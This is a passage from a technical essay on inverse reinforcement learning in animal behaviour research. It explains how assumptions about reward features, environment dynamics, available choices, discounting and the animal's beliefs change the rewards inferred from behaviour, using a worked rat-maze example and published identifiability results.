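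Adding the past directly to the state quickly increases the number of possible states. In a maze with 127 locations, a state that includes both the present and previous locations has 127² = 16,129 possible values, most of which an animal will rarely or never visit. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) uses a more compact kind of memory called a reward machine, which is a set of stages, such as "hasn't eaten yet" and "has eaten", with a different reward in each and rules for moving between them. But different machines can produce the same behaviour after every possible history, so an observer who knows exactly how the agent responds to its past may still not know which machine the agent has.

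### Can the features be learned?

Researchers who represent the reward with a neural network still have to choose the network's inputs. The network can represent almost any function of those inputs, so the reward no longer has to be a weighted sum. *Culturally-attuned AI* used a neural network to infer rewards from people playing a game in which they carried onions around a kitchen. The inputs were the player's location relative to the stove, whether the player had an onion, and other features that the researchers selected by heuristics because they were useful for the task. The network could combine these features in any way, but it could not represent a motive unrelated to them.

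Other methods learn the features. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) extracts recurring patterns (motifs) from recorded behaviour and expresses the reward as a weighted sum of them, with weights that can change over time. To recover the reward from the motifs, the method must subtract the value of future rewards, which it can calculate only when the states are discrete. The paper therefore checks its inferred rewards in discrete settings, not in the continuous, natural movement where learned features would be most useful.

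*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also takes its states from behaviour, treating each short, stereotyped movement of a mouse (a "syllable") as a state and the next syllable as the action. With ten syllables, there are 100 possible pairs. This avoids guessing what the mice cared about in the arena, but the reward can then depend only on which movement follows which, and not on where the mouse is. By the earlier parameter count, a reward that can differ for every pair could also have fitted whatever the mice did. The comparison with dopamine could have failed, so it supports the inferred reward more strongly than the fit does.

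The same loss of empirical content occurs at the junction. The food-only model has one unknown to fit the choices at four distances, so it could fail in three ways. A model that also estimates a travel cost could fail in two. A model flexible enough to give each distance its own reward fits all four percentages whatever they are. It would also fit the choices of the rat that dislikes the exposed entrance, even though it doesn't include the entrance as a feature. Its prediction for a far site five steps away depends on how it fills in between four and six, which is a smoothness assumption like the one in the worm study.

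## What is assumed about the environment

So far, the far path at the junction has always led to food. Suppose instead that it has a gate, which is open on only half the trials. A rat that finds it shut gets nothing on that trial. The rat has learned the odds but can't see the gate from the junction, and the researcher doesn't know that there is a gate. With p = 0.5, the same 80% near choices imply

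f = 0.623 / (0.5 × 0.656) = 1.90.

The researcher, who assumes p = 1, still reports 0.95. But the rat likes the far food almost twice as much as the near food, and mostly chooses the near food because the far food is often out of reach. If someone props the gate open, the researcher will expect no change, but near choices will fall from 80% to 15%.

Here and in the rest of this section, the agent knows how its world works and only the researcher is mistaken.

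Smaller mistakes have less effect at the junction. A gate that is shut on 5% of trials would give f = 1.00, and a far path of five steps instead of four would give 1.05. But the food-only reward has a single unknown, so an error in the dynamics can only raise or lower f. With a less restricted reward, the same error could distort the inferred reward in other ways.

### Two rewards that agree until the floor dries

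Skalse and Abate allow the reward to depend on the next state. Reward can then be redistributed across an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward, which leaves behaviour unchanged. That average depends on the environment's dynamics, so two reward functions that are equivalent in one environment may not be equivalent in another.

Their illustration is a slippery grid that wraps around at the edges. An agent that tries to move right lands straight to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. The other three directions work the same way. The following numbers give one pair of rewards that behaviour on this grid cannot tell apart:

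| Where the agent lands | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| straight right | 1 | −1 |
| diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| straight left | −1 | 1 |

Trying to move right earns 1 on average under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to move left earns −1, and trying to move up or down earns 0. If the floor dries and the agent always lands where it aims, the first reward makes it go right and the second makes it go left.

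Theorem 52 generalises the example. Whenever two environments have different dynamics, some rewards that produce identical behaviour in the first have different optimal policies in the second. Theorem 53 shows that, for any behaviour observed in the first environment, there are pairs of rewards that fit it and come arbitrarily close to ranking policies in opposite orders in the second. The dynamics need to differ in only one state.

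Theorem 62 applies this to a researcher who has the dynamics wrong. None of the three standard choice rules guarantees a reward with the right optimal policies if the assumed dynamics differ at all from the true ones. This is because the dynamics of the environment where someone wants to use the inferred reward can't match both. If they don't match the assumed dynamics, some rewards that look equivalent to the researcher have different optimal policies there. If they don't match the true dynamics, some agents that should act differently there would have behaved identically while the researcher was watching. Theorem 73 extends the result to approximate answers. Any error in the dynamics, however small, rules out a guarantee that the inferred reward is within a distance of less than 0.5 of the true one, on the scale where 1 means opposite rankings.

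These statements describe the worst case, which can be implausible. Suppose the researcher assumes that the agent never slips, but it slips diagonally on 1% of moves. An average reward of 1 for moving right could hide a reward of −1 for landing straight right only if each rightward slip were worth 199. An animal might care that much about a rare event, such as meeting a predator, but a biologist could often rule out such an extreme value.

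Theorems 52 and 53 also assume that the reward depends on the next state. If it depends only on the state and action, it cannot be redistributed across next states, and neither theorem applies. Theorems 62 and 73 depend on these two, so they may not apply either. Skalse and Abate warn that restricting the reward in this way helps only if the agent's true reward has that form, and that a choice rule may still be sensitive to the dynamics for other reasons. For example, the Boltzmann rule would recover the full ranking of policies only if the error in the dynamics affected behaviour exactly as a change in b would.

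The junction example supports their caution. Its reward depends only on which site the rat reaches. Suppose the gate is always open, but the researcher has heard that it sticks and assumes p = 0.5. The researcher then infers f = 1.90, but the true value is 0.95. With the gate open, a far site worth 1.90 would be the better choice, so the inferred reward has the wrong optimal policy even though redistribution is not involved.

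*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two sufficient conditions for a learned reward to carry over to different dynamics. Under the first, a reward learned from one expert carries over to small changes in the dynamics. Under the second, a reward learned from at least two experts, in sufficiently different environments, carries over to any dynamics. These results are consistent with Skalse and Abate, who ask for a guarantee without such conditions.

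### Options the agent did not have

A model of the environment also includes the set of available actions. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. An observer who thinks the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy wrapping and high prices.

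To measure the effect of such errors, they simulated people choosing routes across four 20 × 20 grids with patches of lava and a goal. The simulated person picked the best route from one set, while a robot inferred the reward assuming the person had chosen from a different set. They then calculated the robot's *regret*, which is how much true reward it lost by acting on this inference instead of one based on the right set. They ran 24 trials for each type of error.

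The error was harmless on average when one set contained the other and both included the best route. Mean regret was 0.04 when the robot assumed too few options and −0.04 when it assumed too many. These figures cancel because swapping the assumed and real sets reverses the sign of the regret. Under the paper's Theorem 1, expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same route from either set and each set is equally likely to be the real one.

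This theorem gives a biologist only limited reassurance. A researcher who leaves a route off the list will notice as soon as the animal takes it, so the remaining errors will mostly be listed options that the animal never had. These errors needn't cancel out. Low regret also doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward is accurate. Suppose the researcher's plan of the maze shows a two-step shortcut to the far site, which someone has since walled up. The rat never takes it, and the model can fit this only by lowering the value of the far food, so the best-fitting f drops from 0.95 to 0.61. The researcher still correctly infers that going to the near site is best, so a robot using this reward would lose nothing in the real maze, but the estimate is about a third too low. The researcher could notice the error because the fitted model predicts that the rat will use the shortcut on 11% of trials,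 and it never does.

Errors could be severe when the robot's set included a route better than any the person had and also left out some of the person's real options. Mean regret rose to 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7. In one case, the person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the slightly less bad one. The robot's set contained this route and several shorter ones with less lava. The person therefore seemed to have picked the worst route available, and the robot inferred that they wanted a long walk through lava, the opposite of the truth. The median regret was still zero, so a few large errors account for the high mean.

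Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set of assumed options. A larger set is more likely to include something worse than what the person chose, which keeps the robot from inferring the exact opposite of their preferences. But a larger set can still distort the size of an inferred reward, as the walled-up shortcut shows.

### When accidents look like choices

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that watches an expert in one environment and then acts in another, without knowing how the two differ. The learner chooses a policy that visits each state as often as the expert did, while keeping its choices as varied as possible. The reward depends on the state alone, because the action that reaches a given goal may change with the dynamics.

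In one of their examples, one action leads to a good place worth 1 per step and the other to a bad place worth −1 per step, and there is no way out of either. The expert always aims for the good place but slips into the bad one 10% of the time. In the learner's world nobody slips, so the learner can match the expert's visits only by deliberately choosing the bad place 10% of the time. At g = 0.9, this reduces its expected total from 9 to 7.2. Similarly, a scientist who wrongly assumes that an animal never slips will treat its accidents as evidence of what it likes.

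Their Theorem 1 limits the damage:

loss ≤ g · R · d / (1 − g)²

R is the largest reward in absolute value, and d measures the error in the dynamics. For each state and action, the absolute differences between the two sets of next-state probabilities are added up, and d is the largest total. In the example, d = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The bound is proportional to d, but it concerns how well a copied policy performs, not whether the inferred reward is correct, so it is less reassuring than it may seem next to Theorem 73. It is also loose for patient agents. With rewards between −1 and 1 and g = 0.99, the largest possible loss is 200, and the bound reaches this when d is about 0.02, so an error of one percentage point in how often an action succeeds is enough to make the bound uninformative.

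Viano and colleagues tested the method on five grids where each move had some chance of sending the agent to a random cell, from 0 to 20% for the expert and from 0 to 10% for the learner. The standard method did worse as the two environments diverged. A robust version, which plans as if an opponent sometimes takes control and makes the worst possible move, did much better under mismatch, though it could do slightly worse when there was little mismatch. Its user must also set how often the opponent intervenes, ideally from a rough estimate of the mismatch. The robust version can give an engineer a safer policy, but a biologist would still need to find out how often the animal's moves go wrong.

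Their analysis also shows that when the dynamics are mismatched, there may be no policy that reproduces the expert's visits. In that case no change to the reward can repair the model, which is useful for a researcher to know.

### Estimating the dynamics and the reward together

Researchers who don't know the dynamics can estimate them by counting what follows each action. But animals avoid bad options, so researchers have the least data where the dynamics may matter most. In 100 trials at the gated junction, the rat goes far only 20 times. If it finds the gate open on 10 of them, the true p probably lies between about 0.28 and 0.72, so f probably lies between 1.3 and 3.4.

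*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) uses what an agent avoids as evidence about the environment's dynamics. An agent that takes a long detour around a forest probably finds the forest hard to cross, even if nobody has seen it try. The method looks for the reward and dynamics that together make the agent's choices and the recorded transitions most probable.

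The method was tested on a simulated agent crossing a grid based on a satellite image. Moves succeeded with probability 0.8 in the open and 0.3 in the forest. The true reward had two features, the brightness of the image (which favoured roads) and the goal, each with a weight of 6. The method had to estimate both weights along with 45 parameters describing the transitions. It allows the agent's beliefs about the dynamics to be wrong, but this test assumed that the agent knew the true dynamics.

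Joint estimation recovered the dynamics and the policy more accurately than estimating the dynamics first and then the reward, especially with few demonstrations. It also predicted behaviour better on a second satellite image. These comparisons don't directly measure how close the inferred weights were to 6 and 6.

The method's reward features did not include forest, so the reward could explain the detours only through the forest's brightness. This helped the method, because if the reward could depend on terrain, the detours could be explained either by forest being hard to cross or by it being unpleasant to be in. The junction is an extreme case of this ambiguity. The rat's choices depend on p and f only through their product, so p = 1 with f = 0.95 and p = 0.5 with f = 1.90 fit equally well. Only the record of when the gate was open can distinguish them.

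### A maze can be measured

This record is easy to get, because a researcher can check the gate every morning, measure both paths and push on the walls without a theory of what rats want. The dynamics are therefore often the best supported of the auxiliary assumptions. In a well-built maze, Theorem 62 may matter little in practice. Under the theorem, any error at all rules out a guarantee, but careful measurement can keep the error small, and a restricted reward like the one at the junction then changes only slightly.

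The reply is weaker in field studies. A researcher can open the gate in a maze to see what lies behind it, but can't send a gull along the route it didn't take, in the same wind and at the same hour. If a map-based model treats moves to all neighbouring squares as equally easy, but a westerly wind is carrying the bird, the squares to the east will seem to attract it.

Social settings raise a different difficulty because the environment includes other animals. Suppose a second rat, instead of a gate, blocks the far path on half the trials. The researcher can count how often this happens, but that rate applies only while the second rat behaves the same way. If the first rat starts taking the far path more often, the second may guard it more closely or stop guarding it. To predict which, the researcher needs a hypothesis about what the second rat wants, so the environment dynamics in the model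 of the first rat depend on another inferred reward.

Even in an accurately measured maze, a researcher can be wrong about what the subject's body can do. Measuring the length of a path does not show how reliably the rat can turn into it. Suppose that on half the trials the rat reaches the junction too fast to turn and carries straight on into the near arm. If it enters the near arm on 80% of all trials, it must choose that arm on 60% of the trials when it can turn. Using 60% in the original formula, with the gate open, gives f = 1.25, so the rat values the far food a quarter more than the near food. A researcher who counts every entry into the near arm as a choice gets f = 0.95.

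For the worms on a temperature gradient, the researchers had to assume how a worm moves when it exerts no control. They could measure the plate, but it is hard to see how anyone could film a normally crawling worm that isn't controlling its movement. Similarly, when a startled rat jumps backwards, the researcher must decide whether the jump is an action, which counts as evidence about reward, or something that happened to the rat, which belongs in the dynamics, and can't settle this by measuring the maze more carefully.

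## Discounting and planning horizon

A researcher can time the rat's run to each site, but a stopwatch doesn't show how much the wait matters to the rat. The baseline table assumed a discount factor of g = 0.9. With b = 5 and the same 80% near choices, other discount factors give very different rewards:

| Discount factor g | Inferred reward at the far site |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | f = 0.74 |
| 0.9 | f = 0.95 |
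| 0.8 | f = 1.28 |
| 0.7 | f = 1.76 |
| 0.5 | f = 3.56 |
| 0.25 | f = −6.98 |

Every row fits the 80% exactly. The rat may be patient and like the far food slightly less than the near food, or it may be impatient and like the far food three and a half times as much. It likes the two foods equally if the discount factor g is 0.88, so rounding g to 0.9 is enough to make a researcher conclude that the rat prefers the near food.

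The last row is negative because a very impatient rat also heavily discounts the near food, which is one step away. At g = 0.25, it would choose the near site on 78% of trials even if the far food were worth nothing. The rat actually chooses the near site on 80% of trials, so the reward inferred for the far food must be below zero.

### A horizon that stops short of the food

A discount factor g shrinks rewards gradually as they get more distant, while a planning horizon excludes all rewards beyond a set number of steps. Their effects overlap, and researchers often call 1/(1 − g) the *effective horizon* of a discount factor. It is 10 steps at g = 0.9 and 2 steps at g = 0.5.

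Earlier, lowering b to 1.54 repaired the fit of the model with a three-step horizon but left f undetermined. Lowering g to 0.277 has the same effect, because the near food is then worth 0.277 at the junction, and 5 × 0.277 = ln 4. A fitting program would typically leave f at its starting value, or move it to zero if it penalises large rewards. A reported reward of zero at a distant site may therefore simply mean that the model's agent doesn't look that far ahead.

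### Moving the far site closer

The researcher can separate g from f by running a second experiment with the far site two steps away instead of four. Suppose the rat now goes near on 65.8% of trials, as the baseline model predicts. There are two equations for two unknowns:

g − g⁴·f = (ln 4) / 5 = 0.277

g − g²·f = ln(0.658 / 0.342) / 5 = 0.131

The second gives f = (g − 0.131) / g². Substituting this into the first gives

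g − g³ + 0.131g² = 0.277,

which has two solutions between 0 and 1. One is g = 0.9 with f = 0.95. The other is g = 0.29 with f = 1.89, a very impatient rat that likes the far food almost twice as much as the near food. A rat with a three-step horizon, b = 1.54, g = 0.9 and f = 0.59 would also produce both percentages. The three descriptions disagree at other distances:

| Steps to the far site | g = 0.9, f = 0.95 | g = 0.29, f = 1.89 | Three-step horizon, f = 0.59 |
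|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% near | 22% near | 64% near |
| 2 | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 74% | 77% | 67% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 6 | 88% | 81% | 80% |

A third experiment with both sites one step away would identify the impatient rat, because the delays would be equal and only the foods would differ. A short planning horizon produces a jump in behaviour between three and four steps and no change beyond that.

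These experiments still assume that the far food is worth the same at every distance and that the reward doesn't depend on distance in any other way. Suppose the rat has g = 0.9 and f = 1.32, and the effort of each step gives it a reward of −0.1. It would go near on 80% of trials at four steps and 40% at two. A researcher who leaves out the effort would infer g = 0.76 and f = 1.46 (taking the more patient of the two solutions), mistaking the effort of running for impatience.

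The rat's sensitivity b must also be the same at both distances. If it was 4 at the shorter distance and 5 at the longer one, the correct answer is g = 0.92 and f = 0.89. If b was 4 at both, the answer is g = 0.86 and f = 0.94, which is still close. But at b = 2, no combination of discount factor and reward reproduces both percentages. The second experiment can therefore rule out some combinations of assumptions, whereas the first could not rule out any value of b.

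Finally, both equations assume exponential discounting, in which each extra step of delay reduces value by the same proportion. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), so the proportional loss per step shrinks as the delay grows. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.17 and f = 0.97 also fits both percentages. Switching to it hardly changes f here, but the form of discounting matters more when an agent makes several choices in a row.

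Measurement error is also a practical limit. With 100 trials at each distance, the estimate of g would range from roughly 0.8 to 1, even after the researcher had ruled out the impatient solution.

### When a small error in the discount factor matters

The junction has only one unknown reward, but Skalse and Abate consider unrestricted rewards. Their results parallel their theorems about environment dynamics. Theorem 54 applies to any choice rule under which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, including all three standard rules. It shows that if two discount factors differ and the environment is non-trivial, some rewards that produce identical behaviour at the first discount factor have different optimal policies at the second. An environment is *trivial* if, in every state, all actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. The agent then never has to choose between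 a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later, so its discount factor can't affect which actions are best.

Theorem 55 proves a stronger result under the same conditions. For any behaviour observed at the first discount factor, there are pairs of rewards that fit the behaviour but come arbitrarily close to ranking policies in opposite orders at the second discount factor.

By Theorem 63, a researcher who assumes a different discount factor from the agent's has no guarantee, in a non-trivial environment, of inferring a reward with the right optimal policies. This holds for any discount factor then used to compute the optimal policies, including the agent's own.

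Skalse and Abate remark that it may seem surprising that nearly equal discount factors don't help. The reason is that shaping terms cancel only at the discount factor used to construct them. If the researcher adds g₁·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, and the agent discounts by g₂, the additions leave a remainder over the whole trajectory of

(g₁ − g₂) · Σ g₂ᵗ · Φ(sₜ₊₁),

besides the usual −Φ(s₀). The remainder rewards or penalises every visit to a state according to its potential Φ. The difference g₁ − g₂ may be tiny, but nothing in the behaviour limits how large Φ can be.

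For example, the agent that moves between places A and B switches 80% of the time in A and 20% in B, with g = 0.9 and α = 1. The exact-fit formula allows any values V(A) and V(B). With V(A) = 0 and V(B) = 20, the rewards are −1.61 for staying in A, −18.22 for moving to B, 1.78 for staying in B, and 18.39 for moving back to A. At g = 0.9, the best policy without the entropy bonus is to go to B and stay there, as it is for the trivial reward. At g = 0.8, that policy is still best for the trivial reward, but for this reward it is best to leave B and stay in A. At g = 0.89, the same reversal would require V(B) above 139.

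Such huge, nearly cancelling rewards are implausible for most animals, so the theorems describe a worst case. Restricting the reward can rule out this case. If the reward depends only on the agent's location, B is worth 1.54 more per step than A at g = 0.9 and 2.77 more at g = 0.5. The size of the difference depends on the assumed discount factor, but B is always better. Similarly, at the junction, assuming a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 only moves f from 0.95 to 0.98.

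Restrictions like these also let a researcher choose g by predictive fit, as some studies of mice do. With an unrestricted reward, every discount factor fits equally well.

### What economists have to fix

Building on Rust's 1994 result that the data alone are not enough, Magnac and Thesmar worked out exactly what economists must assume to infer people's utilities (their term for rewards). By their Proposition 2, a researcher must fix three things:

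- the distribution of the unobserved influences on choice, which does the work of the noise in the choice rule
- the discount factor
- the utility of one reference option, both now and in the future

For each way of fixing these, exactly one set of utilities for the other options fits the data. The proposition assumes that the unobserved influences add to utility, that they are independent from one period to the next given the observed state and choice, and that people correctly predict how the state will change. Magnac and Thesmar credit Charles Manski with the economists' counterpart of the trivial reward, a model in which people do not look ahead and which fits the data as well as any other.

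Instead of assuming a discount factor, a researcher can try to infer it from circumstances that change a person's future but not their present. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) studies this approach. In one of its examples, people on an American drug insurance plan pay 25% of their drug costs while their spending for the year is between $275 and $2,510, and then 100% up to $5,726. Someone who has spent $1,000 and someone who has spent $2,400 pay the same for a prescription today, but the second person will soon have to pay full price. If people near the limit cut back before they reach it, they must care about the future.

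Magnac and Thesmar had already proposed a condition of this general kind. It compares two plans. In one, the person chooses some option now, the reference option next time, and whatever is best after that. The other is the same except that the person also chooses the reference option now. Suppose the difference in value between these plans is the same in two known states. The discount factor is then the only solution of a linear equation, provided that the current choice changes the expected benefit of choosing freely next time, rather than having to take the reference option, by different amounts in the two states. Abbring and Daljord object that the difference between the plans includes future values, so a researcher can rarely argue that it is the same in both states.

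Their own condition concerns only immediate utility. They assume that the distribution of the unobserved influences is known and that the utility of the reference option is known up to a constant. They then require two things for Theorem 1:

1. The immediate utility of an option in one state equals that of the same or another option in a second state (or differs by a known amount).
2. Either people's odds of choosing these options over the reference option differ between the two states, or the options differ in their prospects one period ahead, in a way that would matter to someone with a discount factor just above zero.

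The discount factors that fit are then isolated points, and only finitely many lie below any limit short of 1. More than one can still fit, and in one of their examples, with three states and two options, 0.34 and 0.95 both fit exactly. A low discount factor with a large difference in future prospects can have the same effect as a high one with a small difference. The two solutions at the junction, 0.9 and 0.29, arise in much the same way.

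Two further theorems limit the number of discount factors that fit. By Theorem 2, at most ρ fit if the effects of the initial choice disappear once the person has taken the reference option ρ times in a row. In Rust's model of a manager who decides when to replace bus engines, a single replacement resets the mileage to zero, so the discount factor is unique. But the researcher must assume that running a bus costs the same at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord consider questionable. Theorem 3 covers problems that end at a known time T. If the restriction compares two periods, the earlier being t′, at most T − t′ discount factors fit.

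Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) instead assumed that utility follows a formula with a few unknown parameters. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) treats the two approaches as complements, and reports that under the parametric approach the data generally determine a single discount factor. Abbring and Daljord caution that when a researcher combines a formula with a restriction like theirs, it is unclear how much of the answer comes from the formula, which is usually more arbitrary than the restriction. An IRL researcher who writes the reward as a weighted sum of a few features and then estimates g has the same problem.

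Restrictions of this kind can also be tested, because some data fit no permissible discount factor. Such data show the researcher that at least one assumption is false. But a false restriction may also fit the data perfectly and give the wrong utilities, so the researcher needs independent reasons for believing it.

Small samples also make the discount factor harder to estimate. Abbring and Daljord simulated a case with two restrictions that together allow only the true discount factor, 0.90. When they changed the choice probabilities by too little to show at two decimal places, the estimate became two separate ranges, 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.79 to 0.91.

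A field study of mobile phone customers, *Determining consumers discount rates with field studies*, came close to the ideal experiment. Customers moved from a plan with a constant price per minute to one with an allowance. Under the first plan, using the phone today had no effect on later prices, so the researchers could infer how much customers valued calls without knowing the discount factor. They then combined those values with behaviour under the second plan to infer a discount factor of 0.90 per week, which is lower than researchers usually assume. If people applied that factor every week, a benefit 52 weeks away would keep only 0.4% of its value. Few people are that impatient about everything, which suggests that the figure is specific to phone calls or that people do not discount exponentially.

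### Agents that change their minds

Most IRL assumes exponential discounting, although extensive behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people and other animals better (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*). The difference matters because exponential discounting is the only kind under which preferences between future sequences of rewards never change just because time has passed.

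In their example, someone can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). Going home at any point gives 0. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better. Skalse and Abate define three ways to handle this conflict:

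| Type of agent | How it plans | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | keeps to its original preferences | buys the membership and exercises |
| Naive | makes a new plan at each step and expects to follow it | buys the membership and goes home |
| Sophisticated | predicts its own change of mind | goes home without buying |

Under exponential discounting the three types behave identically, so a researcher doesn't need to know which type the agent is. A researcher who assumes an exactly optimal exponential discounter and watches the naive agent would have to conclude that it likes paying for memberships, or at least doesn't mind. The agent actually pays because it has a false belief about what it will do next.

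When every episode must end within a fixed number of steps, the behaviour of noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated agents determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping (Theorems 6 and 7). The modification depends on the type of agent and how it discounts.

Theorem 8 concerns two ways of discounting that give different weights to some delay that can occur in the environment. In some environment with a given number of states, for every reward there is another reward that produces the same behaviour under the first way of discounting but different behaviour under the second. Theorem 9 extends this to nearly all environments in which episodes must end, provided that the two weights for a one-step delay differ. Theorem 9 applies to the junction example, where those weights are 0.9 for the exponential rat and 0.855 for the hyperbolic one.

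The theorems also cover planning horizons, because Skalse and Abate treat a horizon of n steps as a discount function with weight 1 up to n and 0 afterwards. Horizons of three and four steps give the same weight to a one-step delay, so only Theorem 8 applies when comparing them. Both theorems concern using a correctly inferred reward to predict an agent that discounts differently. Skalse and Abate leave the effect of assuming the wrong discount function to future work.

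Economists often use a simpler alternative to hyperbolic discounting. It gives an immediate reward full weight and a reward t periods away a weight of βδᵗ, where β is an extra penalty for any reward that isn't immediate. At the junction, neither food is immediate, so β multiplies both values and has the same effect as a change in b. If β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, the 80% gives f = 0.77 instead of 0.95.

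Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025, written by 2020) study this model for sophisticated agents in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They show that two restrictions on immediate utility usually leave a finite number of possible pairs of β and δ. But the two factors affect choices so similarly that realistic amounts of data determine their product well and each factor poorly. They suggest looking instead for the changes of mind that define this kind of discounting. For example, someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow may also prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. A sophisticated person foresees such a change and may limit their future options, for example by locking away savings, even without an immediate benefit. An exponential discounter with the same information would have no reason to do so.

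### The wait after the reward

Animals in laboratory tests usually seem extremely impatient. According to *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys*, a reward typically loses half its value within one to five seconds for species from apes to guppies. But that calculation depends on which delays the animals take into account.

In a standard test, an animal chooses between a small reward soon and a large one later. If the next trial began as soon as the animal received its reward, choosing the small one would also start the next trial sooner. Experimenters therefore add a *buffer*, a wait after the reward that makes all trials equally long. An animal that maximised its total reward over the session would then always take the larger reward.

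Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden (2013) tested whether monkeys take the buffer into account. According to *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine*, each trial of the standard task lasted six seconds, including a buffer that averaged three. In a second version, the buffer didn't depend on the monkey's choice and was 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 seconds long. The researchers fitted a model in which monkeys maximise their long-run rate of reward but may be wrong about the buffer. The buffer estimate that best explained their choices was shorter than the real buffer, in the standard task and across the lengths in the second version.

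Some arithmetic shows why this can look like impatience. Suppose a monkey believes that every buffer lasts w seconds. A reward R after a delay of D seconds then seems to bring in R/(D + w) per second, which is the same as

(1/w) · R / (1 + D/w).

Apart from the constant factor 1/w, this is hyperbolic discounting with k = 1/w. A monkey that only wants as much juice as possible over the session, and doesn't care how early it comes, therefore chooses like a hyperbolic discounter. The delay that halves a reward's apparent value equals the monkey's estimate of the buffer's length. If the monkey thinks a three-second buffer lasts only one second, rewards will seem to lose half their value when delayed by one second.

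The same issue arises with the rat. The baseline model ends each trial when the rat eats, but the rat still has to walk back. If it maximises food per step and the return journey is as long as the outward one, the near site yields 1 every two steps and the far site yields f every eight, so the sites are equally good at f = 4. If the experimenter makes every trial last eight steps and the rat takes this into account, the sites are equally good at f = 1. So if the rat prefers the near site, the far food could be worth three times as much as the near food in the first case but not in the second.

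The debate over these experiments is a clear case of holist underdetermination. *Rationalizing Decision-Making*, a review of the field, lists many studies in which animals did not account for post-reward delays in their decisions, and describes this as the crucial evidence against the hypothesis that they maximise their long-run rate of reward. Some researchers replied that the hypothesis can still hold if animals can't learn those delays. They gave up an assumption about what the animals know to keep the hypothesis about what the animals are trying to maximise.

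Researchers have tested that assumption separately. If animals overlook the buffer because it is hard to learn, making it more noticeable should make them look more patient. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* reports earlier findings that animals do look more patient when the experimenter signals the buffer's length or marks its end with a small extra reward. Simple impatience would not predict the signal's effect, because the signal changes neither the rewards nor the delays. The result with the extra reward is weaker evidence because that reward also changes what the animal gets.

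*Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* proposes that the error persists because keeping precise track of time takes effort, so an animal does so mainly when its actions can affect the outcome. Its actions can do this before the reward, but much less so during the buffer. The paper's model reproduces the underestimation without assuming that the animal cannot learn.

If the usual tests mismeasure patience, their discount factors should also predict behaviour poorly in other tasks. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, alternated a standard test with a computerised foraging task in which four rhesus monkeys decided when to leave a patch of food. The monkeys were significantly more patient when foraging. Equations from foraging theory with no adjustable parameters predicted when they left, but the discount parameter from the standard test predicted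 this poorly. A monkey's patience in one task was also unrelated to its patience in the other on the same day. A researcher who took a discount factor from the standard test to infer rewards from foraging would therefore have used the wrong one, even though it came from the same monkeys in the same period. The rat study, by contrast, found similar biases in both kinds of task, although it reports that earlier attempts to predict foraging from discounting had failed.

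Some preferences about timing don't fit any ordinary discount factor. The monkeys in *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys* preferred sequences of increasing rewards. An exponential discounter with discount factor g prefers a reward of 1 followed by 2 over a reward of 2 followed by 1 only if 1 + 2g > 2 + g. This requires g to be above 1, which would make the animal willing to wait for ever for a reward. Yet the same monkeys discounted delayed rewards in the usual way in standard tests. Possibly they do discount steeply, but something else about an improving sequence outweighs it. A model in which reward depends only on the current amount of juice can't represent this, because the reward would have to depend on what the monkey received before.

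## What the agent is assumed to know

Monkeys can look impatient because they underestimate the wait after a reward. Similarly, an animal that keeps away from a feeding site can seem to dislike the food there, when it may just not know that the site has any.

As with the gate at the junction, the rat's choices reveal only the product of f, the value of the far food, and p, the probability the rat assigns to finding food at the site. With b and g at their baseline values, that product is 0.95.

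| Rat | Far food's value f | Chance it gives the site of paying | True chance | Near choices now | Near choices if the site always pays and the rat knows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of the food | 0.95 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Wrongly doubtful | 1.90 | 50% | 100% | 80% | 15% |
| Rightly doubtful | 1.90 | 50% | 50% | 80% | 15% |
| Very doubtful | 3 | 32% | 100% | 80% | under 1% |

A rat that believes a path is blocked half the time makes the same choices whether or not the belief is true. The researcher can check the gate to find out whether the path is open, but an open gate is still compatible with f = 0.95, 1.90 or 3, because the check doesn't show what the rat believes.

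The choices do set a lower limit of 0.95 on f, however much the rat doubts the site, because a probability can't exceed 1. Assuming that the rat is sure of the food thus gives the lowest value that fits, not a neutral one. Even this limit holds only if the rat is right about the delays. If it thought the far site was only two steps away, f = 0.77 would fit.

### Choice, belief and measured expectations

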